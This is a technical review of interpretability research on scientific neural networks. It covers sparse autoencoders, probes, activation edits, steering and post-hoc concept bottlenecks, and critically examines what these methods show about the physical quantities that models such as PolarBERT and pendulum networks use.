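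The alternative is to put the error back. Mazur and colleagues follow the circuit-tracing method that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published for language models in 2025. For one particular input, the method builds a local replacement model, which consists of the transcoders plus a stored copy of each reconstruction error. It also fixes how attention distributes information between positions and how strongly the network rescales its activations. With the set of active features held fixed as well, everything that remains is linear. The input to any later feature, before σ is applied, is then an exact sum:

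constant + Σ zᵢ(Dᵢ · u) + Σ e · u + contributions from the network's input.

Here u measures how strongly the later feature depends on the running total at the point where a transcoder's output is added to it. The second sum covers the reconstruction errors of all the earlier MLPs. A diagram of the computation shows each error as an error node next to the feature nodes. These are the same terms as earlier for a single transcoder, except that there is one u for each point where an MLP adds its output.

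Restoring the errors makes the output match the original by construction, apart from rounding. Mazur and colleagues checked this by using the local replacement model for only one of the four steps of image generation. When they used it for the last step, the final latents had a similarity of 1.0000 to the original ones. Using it for the first step instead lowered the similarity to 0.985 and made the mean squared difference about 300 times larger, because the remaining three steps amplified tiny rounding differences.

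The features supply only part of the exact sum. In simplified diagrams for features in the image stream, feature nodes accounted for 46% of the total, excluding the constant, error nodes for 30%, and the network's input for 12%. The rest was lost in simplifying the diagrams. The 30% includes contributions from features that the procedure had found but not traced further, as well as reconstruction error. For features in the text stream, feature nodes accounted for 84%.

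An error node also has no incoming edges. The local replacement model stores e as a constant, but in the original network e depends on the layer's input. Changing an early feature therefore changes the errors of later layers, and the diagram has no path for that effect. This makes error nodes bypasses in the sense used earlier.

A diagram can still help to choose useful interventions. Mazur and colleagues tried to make the image model follow prompts for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, by suppressing a feature for red and three others. The requested colour appeared in 36.2% of images without any intervention, and in 82.1% when they chose the three other features from the diagram. When they instead chose three that tended to be active together with the red feature, the colour appeared in 76.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference from 82.1%. However, suppressing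 the features chosen from the diagram destroyed the object less often (13.8% against 21.7%).

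## Does near-perfect reconstruction show which physical variables are used?

A dictionary that leaves part of an activation unexplained may miss a variable that matters to the network. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a dictionary that reconstructs the activation almost perfectly and has a few features with clear physical meanings. Yet removing those features hardly changed the accuracy of the network's predictions, while a second component trained on the same activation did depend on them.

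### The detector and the event summary

IceCube is a neutrino telescope at the South Pole, with 5,160 light sensors in a cubic kilometre of ice. When a neutrino interacts in or near the ice, the resulting particles emit light, and researchers infer the neutrino's direction from when and where the sensors detect this light. Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy (2024), in *PolarBERT*, trained a transformer on unlabelled IceCube data so that others could adapt it to particular tasks with fewer labelled events. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues studied a version adapted to predict direction. They used one million simulated events, whose true directions are known.

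For each event, PolarBERT receives up to 127 pulses of light. Each pulse has a time, a charge (which measures the amount of light), a sensor number and a flag. The flag marks auxiliary pulses, which the detector recorded in less detail because no neighbouring sensor on the same cable registered light within a microsecond. These pulses are more likely to be noise. An event counts as clean if auxiliary pulses make up less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its charge.

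Eight transformer blocks turn the pulses into a summary of 256 numbers. Another network, the direction head, predicts the direction from this summary alone. The summary is therefore a bottleneck, and by construction it mediates the pulses' entire effect on the predicted direction.

However, we can't tell from the wiring what any of the 256 numbers represents. A direction in the sky takes only two numbers, so the summary has room for much that the head doesn't need, probably including the event's brightness. Before the direction training, PolarBERT learned to fill in hidden sensor numbers and to estimate an event's total charge, a measure of its brightness, from the summary. A linear probe recovered the total charge almost perfectly at that stage, with an R² of 0.997, and still reached 0.960 after the direction training.

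### What the reconstruction scores establish

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues fitted a sparse autoencoder to the summary, with a dictionary of 1,024 features, of which an average of 16 are active per event. They chose its settings by reconstruction quality and sparsity, without using any physical labels. The reconstruction has an R² of about 0.994. Replacing each summary with its reconstruction moved the network's predicted direction by an average of 0.65°, compared with 56° when they replaced every summary with the average one. Three more dictionaries, trained from different random seeds, scored almost the same.

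On average, then, the dictionary loses very little of what the head needs, but the scores don't show that its features are the right units for describing the network. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, fitted dictionaries to a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. These dictionaries left 0.6% to 6.5% of the variance unexplained. Dictionaries fitted to an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, left 0.6% to 3.7%, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if the network has learned nothing.

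Good reconstruction also doesn't require reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that, in language models, reconstruction came close to its full-data level with a hundredth of the data. But only 2% of the features in one dictionary then closely matched those of the full-data version. With a tenth of the data, 29% did.

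### From association to intervention

To find out what the PolarBERT features represent, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues ranked them by how well they separated clean events from events dominated by auxiliary pulses. A feature's score is the probability that it activates more strongly on a random clean event than on a random auxiliary-dominated one, so 0.5 is chance. The main candidates had to score at least 0.75, and the researchers scored them again on new events.

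They then repeated the comparison using only events with similar pulse counts, total charge and true direction. This matching rules out features that merely follow one of those quantities. For example, clean events were 15 times as common among one feature's strongest activations as in the whole sample, but the feature scored only 0.51 after matching.

The strongest feature to pass was active on bright, clean events, scoring 0.91 on new events and 0.79 after matching. It also separated bright clean events from dim clean ones (0.82), so it reflects both brightness and cleanliness. A weaker clean feature and a feature for auxiliary activity passed too. When the researchers added artificial auxiliary pulses to events, the auxiliary feature became more active and the bright-clean feature less active, which is good evidence that their names fit. A similar bright-clean feature appeared in all four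 dictionaries and passed every control in three, while the auxiliary feature passed every control in only one.

Finally, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set a feature's coefficient to zero, rebuilt the summary from the remaining features and ran the direction head on it. Removing the bright-clean feature raised the average angular error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for removing unrelated features that were active about as often. Removing the bright-clean feature changed the error by less than 0.05° in all four dictionaries.

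Because event quality could be spread over many features, they also removed whole families of features. The clean family has 194 features whose average activation falls steadily as the share of auxiliary pulses rises, and the auxiliary family has 135 features with the opposite trend. In the main dictionary, removing either family changed the error by at most 0.02°, while removing control sets of 194 features with similar activity raised it by a median of 7.7°.

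Removing the auxiliary family had no effect in any of the four dictionaries. Removing the clean family, or just its five most frequently active features, had no effect in three. In the fourth, either removal changed the output by about 10°. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues attribute this change to one feature that the reconstruction depends on heavily and that failed the tests for a clean feature.

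They also wrote new values into the features, for example by giving auxiliary-dominated events the feature values of clean events and vice versa. None of ten such experiments had a larger effect than its controls.

These results are average changes in error, whereas the 56° for the average summary is how far the predictions themselves moved. If removing a feature turned predictions towards the true direction as often as away from it, the average error would barely change. This cancellation probably doesn't explain the whole result, because moving an accurate prediction usually makes it worse, and bright events tend to have accurate predictions. Reporting how far the predictions moved would show how much it explains.

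### What the direction head depends on

A dictionary trained to reconstruct the summary may break it into features that don't match the ones the direction head uses. An alternative is to train the dictionary to preserve the network's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced this method for language models in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained each dictionary with its reconstruction replacing the model's original activations. In GPT-2 Small, such a dictionary needed about 28 active features per token to preserve the model's performance as well as a standard one did with 69.

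However, the activations in later layers then differed much more from the originals, and the features changed with the random starting point. The dictionary may therefore preserve the output through a computation that the original network doesn't perform. Braun and colleagues largely solved both problems by also penalising errors in later layers, which raised the number of active features to 37. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) instead recommends ordinary training followed by a short stage that optimises both reconstruction and preservation of the output.

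Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four dictionaries to preserve the direction head's output. The two with no other reconstruction target contained 16 and 11 features whose removal affected the predicted direction more than the controls did, but none of these features passed the tests for a physical concept. Neither dictionary had a bright-clean feature (the best score was 0.53). This would be expected if the head does not use event quality, since these dictionaries can discard whatever the head does not use. The failed concept tests are weaker evidence about which variables the head uses, because many sets of features could preserve the same output.

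The other two dictionaries are more informative because they also had to reconstruct the summary. Each contained six features that affected the predicted direction and a separate bright-clean feature (scores of 0.87 and 0.88). Removing the bright-clean feature had no effect.

The researchers also measured the head's sensitivity without using a dictionary. For each event i, they computed the Jacobian Jᵢ, a 3 × 256 table of how strongly each component of the predicted direction responds to a small change in each number of the summary. They averaged JᵢᵀJᵢ over 8,000 events. The leading eigenvector of this average is the axis along which small changes to the summary affect the prediction most.

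On separate events, this axis accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity. Its cosine similarity was at most 0.15 with the validated features and at most 0.1 with a probe for total charge. Random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.06. Moving the summary along the axis changed the predicted direction differently for each event, so the axis has no simple physical interpretation.

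The 98% is an average dominated by a few events where the head responds strongly to small changes, and it barely responds to them on most others. For the median event, the axis captured none of the head's sensitivity, so the head doesn't have a hidden one-number bottleneck along this axis.

One dictionary feature did have a large effect. It is dense (active on about 41% of events), and its average activation rises with total charge. Removing it raised the angular error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim clean ones. Its counterparts in the other dictionaries had similar effects, which shows that the removal test can detect a feature that matters.

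But this feature doesn't measure brightness. Its activation on individual events had almost no correlation with their charge (0.05), and it separated high-charge from low-charge events barely better than chance. Both raising and lowering its value made the predictions worse. The head seems to work best when the feature is near its usual value for each event, and changing it may produce a summary unlike any the head received in training. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

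### A second head on the same summary

Brightness and cleanliness should matter more for judging how accurate a predicted direction is. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore trained an uncertainty head, a small network that receives the same 256 numbers and predicts log(1 + angular error in degrees). They left the rest of PolarBERT unchanged and repeated the removals. The table compares the two heads. The changes are for the main dictionary, and the other columns show how many dictionaries led to the same conclusion.

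| Features removed | Change in direction error | Dictionaries with no effect | Change in predicted log error | Dictionaries with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean feature | +0.03° | 4 of 4 | +0.31 | 4 of 4 |
| Both clean features | +0.03° | 4 of 4 | +0.32 | 4 of 4 |
| Clean family | −0.02° | 3 of 4 | +0.78 | 4 of 4 |
| Core of the clean family | +0.02° | 3 of 4 | +0.37 | 4 of 4 |
| Auxiliary feature | 0.00° | 3 of 3 | −0.059 | 1 of 3 |
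| Auxiliary family | −0.01° | 4 of 4 | −0.085 | 4 of 4 |

A change of +0.31 in the predicted log error raises a predicted error of 10° to about 14°. For comparison, replacing the summary with its average changed the predicted log error by 0.85 on average. The signs make physical sense. The head predicts a larger error without the features that indicate a bright, clean event, and a smaller one without those that indicate auxiliary activity.

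The uncertainty head also helps identify well-reconstructed events. The median angular error was 51.3° over all events, 20.2° among the brightest 20% by total charge, and 3.2° among the 20% with the lowest predicted error. The bright-clean feature couldn't select that last group alone because it is active on only about 14% of events. A good error estimate combines information from across the summary.

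The summary and the dictionary are the same in both halves of the table, so the difference must come from the heads. If v is a small change to the summary, a head's output changes by approximately Jv, where J is that head's Jacobian. The same v can therefore have a large effect on one head and none on another. Whether a network uses a feature depends on both the representation and the component that receives it. Even a perfect reconstruction of the summary couldn't show whether the network uses a feature, because it contains no information about J.

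Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, found a similar dependence within a single image classifier. Changing an image's background shifts the classifier's class scores. Shu weakened the response of a fixed group of 384 units to such changes by 10%. This increased the background's average effect on the difference between one pair of class scores and reduced it for another pair. Both effects were tiny, but they came from the same run of the network. Even the sign of a group's contribution can therefore depend on which output a researcher examines.

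### Could PolarBERT still use brightness?

The uncertainty head is a new component, so its dependence on brightness doesn't show how PolarBERT predicts directions. The removals also test only the last step of that prediction. The direction has mostly been computed by then, since a linear probe on the summary predicted the true direction with an average error of 61.0°, compared with 59.0° for the direction head. The eight blocks before the summary could have used brightness or event quality to compute the direction, even if the head no longer needs them.

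Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did run some tests on earlier blocks. In block 2, they found a feature that indicated an event's depth in the detector almost perfectly (a score of 0.986), and removing it changed the direction error by less than 0.01°. But later blocks also receive a separate vector for each pulse, and these vectors carry information about sensor positions, so the summary is not a bottleneck at that stage. The network could still get depth information from these vectors after depth was removed from the summary, so the result doesn't show that the network ignores depth.

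Disabling one component can also leave the same information available elsewhere in its layer. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, studied a transformer that estimates galaxies' redshifts, which indicate their distances. One attention head in its first block held the clearest linear information about how spread out a galaxy looks, but disabling that head had a negligible effect. Replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, however, cut the R² of the redshift estimates from 0.931 to 0.556. The model did use the information, but it was distributed across several heads.

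The family removals in PolarBERT make this explanation less likely there, but they cover only features whose average activation follows the share of auxiliary pulses. A more thorough test would erase all linear information about brightness and event quality from the summary. Neeraj and Sarkar ran a similar test on the Particle Transformer, whose final summary of each jet has 128 numbers. Erasing all linear information about a set of known jet quantities, including mass, shape and the number of particles, cut the accuracy from 0.746 to 0.413. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.699. Yet none of the 12,211 dictionary features they tested in a late layer passed all their tests for a reproducible physical feature that affects the output.

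The two studies examined different networks and tasks, so the jet result doesn't contradict the PolarBERT one. The PolarBERT result covers only one model, simulated events and a few validated features, mostly in one layer. But the jet classifier shows that a network can depend strongly on known physical quantities even when no single dictionary feature reveals it.

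## What can be learned by intervening on the original network?

Researchers can also use a surrogate just to find a direction in an activation to test on the original network, rather than to replace the network. They change the original activation along that direction, leave the rest of it unchanged, including the reconstruction error, and run the original later layers. Any change in the output then happens in the original network, even if the surrogate imitates it poorly.

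### Two ways to edit an activation

To remove dictionary feature k, researchers subtract its coefficient zₖ times its direction Dₖ from the original activation h:

h′ = h − zₖDₖ.

Setting zₖ to zero and decoding would instead give ĥ − zₖDₖ, which also drops the reconstruction error e. A change in the output could then come from removing e rather than from removing the feature.

The other edit needs only a direction, which can come from a linear probe. Let û be a vector of length 1 in that direction, and let h(s) and h(s′) be the activations for two states of the system. Overwriting the component of h(s) along û with the value from s′ gives

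h′ = h(s) + û(û·h(s′) − û·h(s)).

The new activation has the same component along û as h(s′) and matches h(s) in every direction perpendicular to û. Subtracting a feature, by contrast, may leave some of the component along Dₖ. If Dₖ has length 1, subtraction reduces that component by zₖ, but e and the other features can also contribute to it.

### Overwriting energy

Liao and Cao trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its angle and angular velocity. A linear probe on the hidden layer recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00. They then overwrote the energy direction for many pairs of states and recorded how one number in the prediction changed. Their score τ, the correlation between this change and the difference in energy between the two states, was −0.01, so the prediction did not follow the new energy.

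Next, they froze the network and trained a small head on the same hidden layer to predict the pendulum's turning point (the largest angle it reaches), which depends only on the energy. The same edits now gave a τ of +0.97. A more conservative estimate was +0.17, still significantly above zero. The table shows their main scores for several systems.

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ for next state | τ for head |
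|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Orbiting bodies | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Waves | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

Liao and Cao edited the deepest encoder layer of Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model that other researchers had trained to predict fluid flows and similar systems. The output of a head trained on that layer changed by about 62% of the difference in kinetic energy, while the model's own prediction hardly changed. However, Poseidon-B is a U-Net, so extra connections carry information from earlier layers around the deepest one. The model's prediction could depend on energy information from those connections, whereas the head receives only the edited layer.

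### How a correlation can miss an effect

A τ near zero doesn't rule out that the network uses energy. The earlier formula for a pendulum's energy E fixes its momentum up to a sign:

p = ±√(2(E − 1 + cos q)).

Suppose a network computed the next momentum, p, from the angle, the energy and the direction of swing. Raising the energy would raise p for a pendulum swinging forwards and lower it for one swinging backwards. If the data contain both directions equally, the effects cancel and τ is 0, even though every prediction depends on the energy.

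Liao and Cao say their next-state score is based on a single output coordinate, so this cancellation could affect it. They also report that the slope of the response was no larger than for random directions, but slopes cancel in the same way. Averaging the absolute value of the change would avoid this problem.

The same problem affects their explanation of when a quantity moves the prediction. They find that a quantity does so if it is roughly a weighted sum of the output coordinates, as total momentum is of the velocities, but not if it is a nonlinear function of them, such as energy. In Poseidon-B, for example, τ near the output was +0.36 for total horizontal velocity and −0.04 for kinetic energy. They take the response to weighted sums as a by-product of overlap with the output, and the lack of response to energy as a sign that the network doesn't use it. But a correlation could show this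 pattern even if the network used both kinds of quantity. One of the scores for total momentum is also −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation.

The conclusion about the pendulum is probably still right. The angle and angular velocity fully determine the next state, so the network can predict it without first computing the energy.

### Does the training objective decide what a network uses?

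Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. The pendulum comparison doesn't test this directly, because both halves used the same motion-predicting network and differed only in the component reading its activations. The neutrino model's event-quality features likewise affected the output of a new uncertainty head but hardly affected that of the direction head. A head that predicts the turning point has to depend on energy in some form. If the head were linear and output the energy itself, it would be the probe, and its response would follow from the overwriting formula.

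Training separate networks on different objectives is a better test. For waves on a 32-point grid, a probe recovered the energy with an R² of only 0.13 from a network trained to predict the next state, but 0.99 from one trained to predict an energy-related target. The objective therefore affected what the network represented. The R² of 0.99 in the table's wave row matches the second network, so that row doesn't compare two ways of reading the same representation.

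In another experiment, Liao and Cao compared 12 models on a task that could be solved either from the relevant quantity or from a misleading shortcut. The quantity was decodable with an R² of 1.00 in all 12. The τ for a head minus the τ for the model's own output was about −0.13 for the models that relied on the shortcut and +0.66 for the others. On data where the shortcut failed, accuracy was 0.14 for the first group and 1.00 for the second.

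Decodability could not have predicted these failures. The correlation of 0.97 between the difference in τ and accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models fall into two groups and any measure that separates the groups cleanly would have a correlation close to 1.

### Features in networks that solve equations

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) subtracted dictionary features from physics-informed networks, whose training penalises violations of a known equation. They trained three networks for each of 12 equations describing systems such as spreading heat, shock waves and solitary waves. Each network has five layers of 128 units and maps a position x and a time t to the solution u at that point.

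The dictionaries had 512 features and explained more than 99.9% of the variance. But about 170 features were active at a typical point, more than the layer's 128 units, so the dictionaries reached this accuracy without describing each point with just a few features. On one shock-wave network, a stronger sparsity penalty cut the number of active features from 177 to 29 and raised the mean squared error only from 0.0005 to 0.0023.

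Patil and colleagues named the features by comparing their activity with physical quantities computed from independent solutions of the equations. They ran the same analysis on untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations, and counted a match only if it was stronger than in 95% of these comparison networks. For the first six equations, the best feature met this threshold for 13 of 25 quantities. No feature met it for the heat equation, because almost any network represents smooth functions of position and time.

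They then wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations. All five held, and 23 of 24 individual checks passed. In one shock-wave problem, for example, a probe recovered the equation's diffusion term (which is proportional to the solution's curvature in space) with an R² of 0.99, compared with a threshold of 0.15 from the comparison networks. A cubic polynomial in x, t and u reached only 0.36, so the layer was not merely repeating the output.

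This is strong evidence that training put the diffusion term into the activations, but not that the network uses it, because all five predictions concern probes and correlations. The network returns only u, and the diffusion term appears explicitly in the training penalty, not in the calculation of u.

Intervening on the network tests more directly whether it uses a quantity. Patil and colleagues subtracted the feature that best matched each quantity and measured how much the solution changed at each point. On average, 48–49% of the total change fell in the fifth of the domain where the quantity was largest, compared with the 20% that an even spread would give. For control features that changed the solution by a similar overall amount, the share was 21–26%.

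For the last hidden layer, this result follows from the algebra. The output is a weighted sum of the layer's units, u = W·h + b, so subtracting feature k lowers u by

Δu = zₖ(W·Dₖ).

W·Dₖ is the same number everywhere, so the change is exactly proportional to the feature's activity zₖ. Patil and colleagues chose the feature because its activity followed the quantity, so its effect had to follow the quantity too. They point out this proportionality and therefore also tested earlier layers, where the correlation between effect and activity was 0.76 to 0.91.

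However, the network processes each point separately, so removing a feature from any layer can't change the solution at points where that feature is inactive. The researchers also used only control features whose correlation with the quantity was below 0.3. Much of the difference between 48% and 26% therefore probably comes from how they selected the features.

A more demanding test measures how much the edited solution violates the equation. For the heat equation, removing the matched features from the second-to-last hidden layer increased the squared violation 2.2 times as much as removing controls did. For the Schrödinger equation, the ratio was 3.4. Patil and colleagues had predicted the same pattern for the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population, but there removing the controls increased the squared violation about 11 times as much as removing the matched features.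 A feature's name therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the network relies on it to satisfy the equation.

The subtracted directions are also partly arbitrary. When Patil and colleagues retrained a dictionary, each feature had a counterpart with similar activity (a correlation of 0.81 to 0.86), but the directions were barely more alike than random ones (a cosine similarity of 0.27 against 0.255). They explain that the layer's activations vary mainly along a few dimensions, so many sets of directions can produce the same activity. Much of each direction then probably lies outside those dimensions, where the features' contributions have to cancel. Subtracting one feature would leave the other contributions uncancelled and produce an activation that never occurs on real inputs.

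### Steering three physics models

Steering means pushing an activation along a direction, often beyond its normal range, while the network runs, to see whether the output changes as expected. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (*Physics Steering*, 2025) steered Walrus, the fluid model whose dictionary had no distinct set of features for local rotation. Hu, Glatt and Liu (*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, 2026) steered a graph network that predicts flow past a cylinder. Qi and Earls (*Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States*, 2026) steered a network that represents the quantum state of many interacting spins.

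| Network | What the researchers changed | What moved | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walrus | Added the average difference between two kinds of flow | Vortices, diffusion, speed | Both signs, but no random directions |
| Graph network | Rotated pairs of dictionary features | Timing of vortices | Same method without the dictionary |
| Quantum-state network | Rescaled one dictionary feature | Magnetisation or spin correlations | Change in energy, but no other features |

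Fear and colleagues took the activations of Walrus's last block before the decoder, averaged them over simulations with vortices, and subtracted their average over smooth flows. Adding this difference to the activations for a smooth flow produced vortices, and subtracting it when the flow had vortices removed them. The same difference also worked in other systems. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid to rotate, it turned drifting spots into spirals.

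They judged these effects from images and reported no quantitative score. They found that flows close to forming vortices need only a small push. Almost any disturbance might grow into a vortex in such flows, so a random direction of the same size would have been an important control. They also considered another explanation for the removal of vortices. Walrus predicts the change at each step, so an edit that suppressed these changes could preserve a smooth starting flow.

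Adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects, which makes both explanations less likely. But in a heated fluid, adding and subtracting it both increased convection when the direction kept its spatial pattern. Averaging the direction over space restored the expected difference. Strong steering also distorted the pressure and velocity fields until they were unphysical.

The graph network's vortices gradually drift out of step with the flow it is predicting. To shift their timing, Hu and colleagues looked for pairs of dictionary features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. Rotating such a pair by an angle φ,

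zᵢ′ = zᵢ cos φ − zⱼ sin φ, zⱼ′ = zᵢ sin φ + zⱼ cos φ,

shifts the oscillation in time without changing its strength. They optimised the angles to match a target eight steps ahead, about a third of a cycle. This removed 26.1% of the squared error, compared with 16.0% when they rotated the activation's principal components and 4.1% when they rotated its original units. Rescaling individual features instead more than doubled the error, and fixing them at constant values raised it nearly sixfold.

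The dictionary gave better control than the alternatives, although Hu and colleagues chose the settings and measured the results on the same simulation. The remaining error was still 99% of the target's root-mean-square size. Because they optimised the rotation to produce the desired output, its success shows that these features can shift the vortices, but not that the network normally uses them to control the vortices' timing.

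Qi and Earls trained their network on a chain of 40 spins by minimising the system's energy. In one setting, a dictionary feature had a correlation of 0.99 with the magnetisation, which measures the excess of up spins over down spins. In an untrained network, the best correlation was 0.16. Rescaling the feature shifted the predicted magnetisation smoothly, while the energy changed by less than 0.02%. Qi and Earls conclude that the feature controls the magnetisation and that rescaling the feature leaves the rest of the state largely undisturbed.

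Both conclusions need a comparison with other features. The dictionary covers the last layer, and the output for each spin is a choice between up and down. Multiplying the feature's coefficient by α adds

(α − 1)zₖ(Dₖ·w)

to the log-odds of "up", where w is the difference between the output weights for up and down. Since zₖ is never negative, the push has the same sign at every spin where the feature is active. Almost any active feature with a nonzero Dₖ·w could therefore shift the magnetisation steadily in one direction.

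The stable energy is also weak evidence that the edit is specific. The network approximates the lowest-energy state, and near a minimum, a change of size ε in the state changes the energy only in proportion to ε², though it can change the magnetisation in proportion to ε. So any small edit would probably leave the energy almost unchanged.

The graph-network and quantum-state studies also decode the edited features, which leaves out the reconstruction error. Their results therefore strictly describe the network with the dictionary inserted, rather than the original network.

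### Sensitivity without use

A controlled steering test can show that the later layers are sensitive to a direction. But the network uses that direction only if its component also varies between ordinary inputs and the output depends on that variation. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) took generated videos with leftward motion and pushed the activations along a probe's direction for rightward motion. This reversed the motion more often than a text prompt did in all three models tested, while pushing the opposite way never reversed it. The reversal therefore wasn't something any push of that kind would cause, but the activations may still have been unlike those in unedited videos.

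Intervening along a direction can change the output even if the network never uses that direction on real inputs. Suppose an activation has two relevant numbers, a and b. On all real inputs, a equals the energy and b is 0. The later layers add b to the output and do not use a. Suppose we overwrite the component along û = (1, 1)/√2 with its value from a state whose energy is higher by d. This adds d/2 to both a and b, so the output rises by d/2. The response follows the energy perfectly (τ = 1), although the energy has no effect on the output for any real input.

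An ordinary regularised probe would avoid this direction, because b carries no information. A search for directions with a large effect on the output could find it, and a dictionary feature could include part of b by accident.

According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), one group showed that edits can succeed through such dormant pathways, and another disputed how common this is in practice. The paper adds artificial pathways to real models to create cases where the correct answer is known, then uses those cases to test methods for detecting misleading edits. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike the network's natural ones. Some of these differences are harmless, but others activate hidden pathways and appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

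Overwriting a component with its value from another state is safer than strong steering, because the component stays within its natural range. But its combination with the other components can still be unnatural. A pendulum's angle and angular velocity determine its energy, so an activation with the energy of one state and everything else from another may not match any possible state of the pendulum.

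### Use without a response

A network can also use a quantity yet barely respond when researchers overwrite it, because other directions carry copies of it. Liao and Cao showed this with heads trained to output an energy-related quantity, which must depend on energy. τ was +0.70 with a hidden layer of 16 units but only +0.19 with 64, although the probe's R² was 0.98 in both cases. They attribute the drop to more redundant copies in the wider layer.

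Editing more directions at once reduces this problem. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) fitted a sequence of probes for the direction of motion, each at right angles to the previous ones, and needed 25 before the R² fell below 0.1. Editing the activations along 20 of these directions to encode a new direction of motion cut a separate probe's error in reading it from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. Because the edit was checked with another probe, this result shows how widely the information is spread but doesn't show how the model's output responds.

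Liao and Cao tested the pendulum's next-state prediction with up to 16 energy directions at once and again found slopes no larger than for random directions. This makes hidden copies a less likely explanation for the pendulum, though effects of opposite sign could still cancel out.

An intervention can have no effect even without redundancy, because a probe looks for a direction that predicts the quantity, and the later layers may respond to a different one. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a direction in a learned representation of fluids predicted spectral shape (how the flow's fluctuations are divided among large and small scales) almost perfectly, but pushing the representation along that direction had no effect.

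A clear response to editing one direction can show that the direction matters, but not that the quantity affects the output only through it. Liao and Cao also built a pendulum network with a bottleneck of two numbers. A linear probe could recover almost nothing about the energy from them (R² of about 0.003), because they encoded the pendulum's state instead. But the energy could still affect the output only through those two numbers, and a researcher could vary both across their whole range. In a layer of 64 units or more, researchers can test only a small share of the possible directions and states, and their results cover only those they test.

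## Can a bottleneck be installed after training?

Researchers can rebuild the network so that its predictions must pass through the surrogate, instead of editing activations. The surrogate's variables then form a real bottleneck, but only in the rebuilt network, which may work differently from the original. The main experiments so far have used images and text, and the work in physics is only partly comparable.

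### Concept layers on frozen networks

Let f(x) now stand for the activation that a trained network computes from an input x, usually just before its final layer. The original prediction is g(f(x)). Researchers freeze f, discard g and compute

h(π(f(x)))

instead. Here π turns the activation into a list of concept scores, and h is a newly trained head that predicts from those scores alone.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced this method for image classifiers in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). For each concept, they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and fitted a linear boundary between the two groups of activations. An image's score for the concept is the component of its activation perpendicular to the boundary. The paired images can come from a different dataset, so the main dataset needs no concept labels. The new head is a weighted sum of the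 scores, trained with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights.

The table gives their results as accuracies, except for skin lesions, where it gives the probability that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The last column is for a variant with a connection that bypasses the concepts, discussed below.

| Task | Concepts | Original network | Concepts only | With extra connection |
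|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 170 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| 200 bird species | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points, so the new model must have classified at least 18.1% of the images differently from the original. But even equal accuracy wouldn't show that the original network relies on the concepts. Suppose g, π and h are all linear, with matrices W, P and V. The two models give the same output for an activation a only if Wa = VPa. For them to do so for every activation, the original head must respond only to combinations of the concept directions.

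A sparse dictionary can also supply the concepts. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out that concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders both describe activations with learned directions and non-negative coefficients. The two methods differ mainly in whether human labels or reconstruction determines the directions. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from a frozen network's activations and uses a multimodal language model to summarise and score them. It then rebuilds each activation from a few selected concepts and trains a linear layer on the rebuilt activations.

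### How meaningless concepts can preserve accuracy

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, proved that a bottleneck of random scores can reproduce the original predictions exactly. Their proof makes three assumptions:

1. The activations have d numbers but vary along only m directions, so that a = Uz, where U is a fixed matrix and z has m numbers.
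2. The original head applies a matrix W to the activation and converts the result to probabilities.
3. The scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix with at least m rows and σ is an invertible function.

Undoing σ gives σ⁻¹(c) = PUz. Because P is random, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1, so its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers z. Multiplying by U then recovers the activation:

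a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c).

The new head can therefore rebuild the activation from the scores and apply W to it, just as the original head did.

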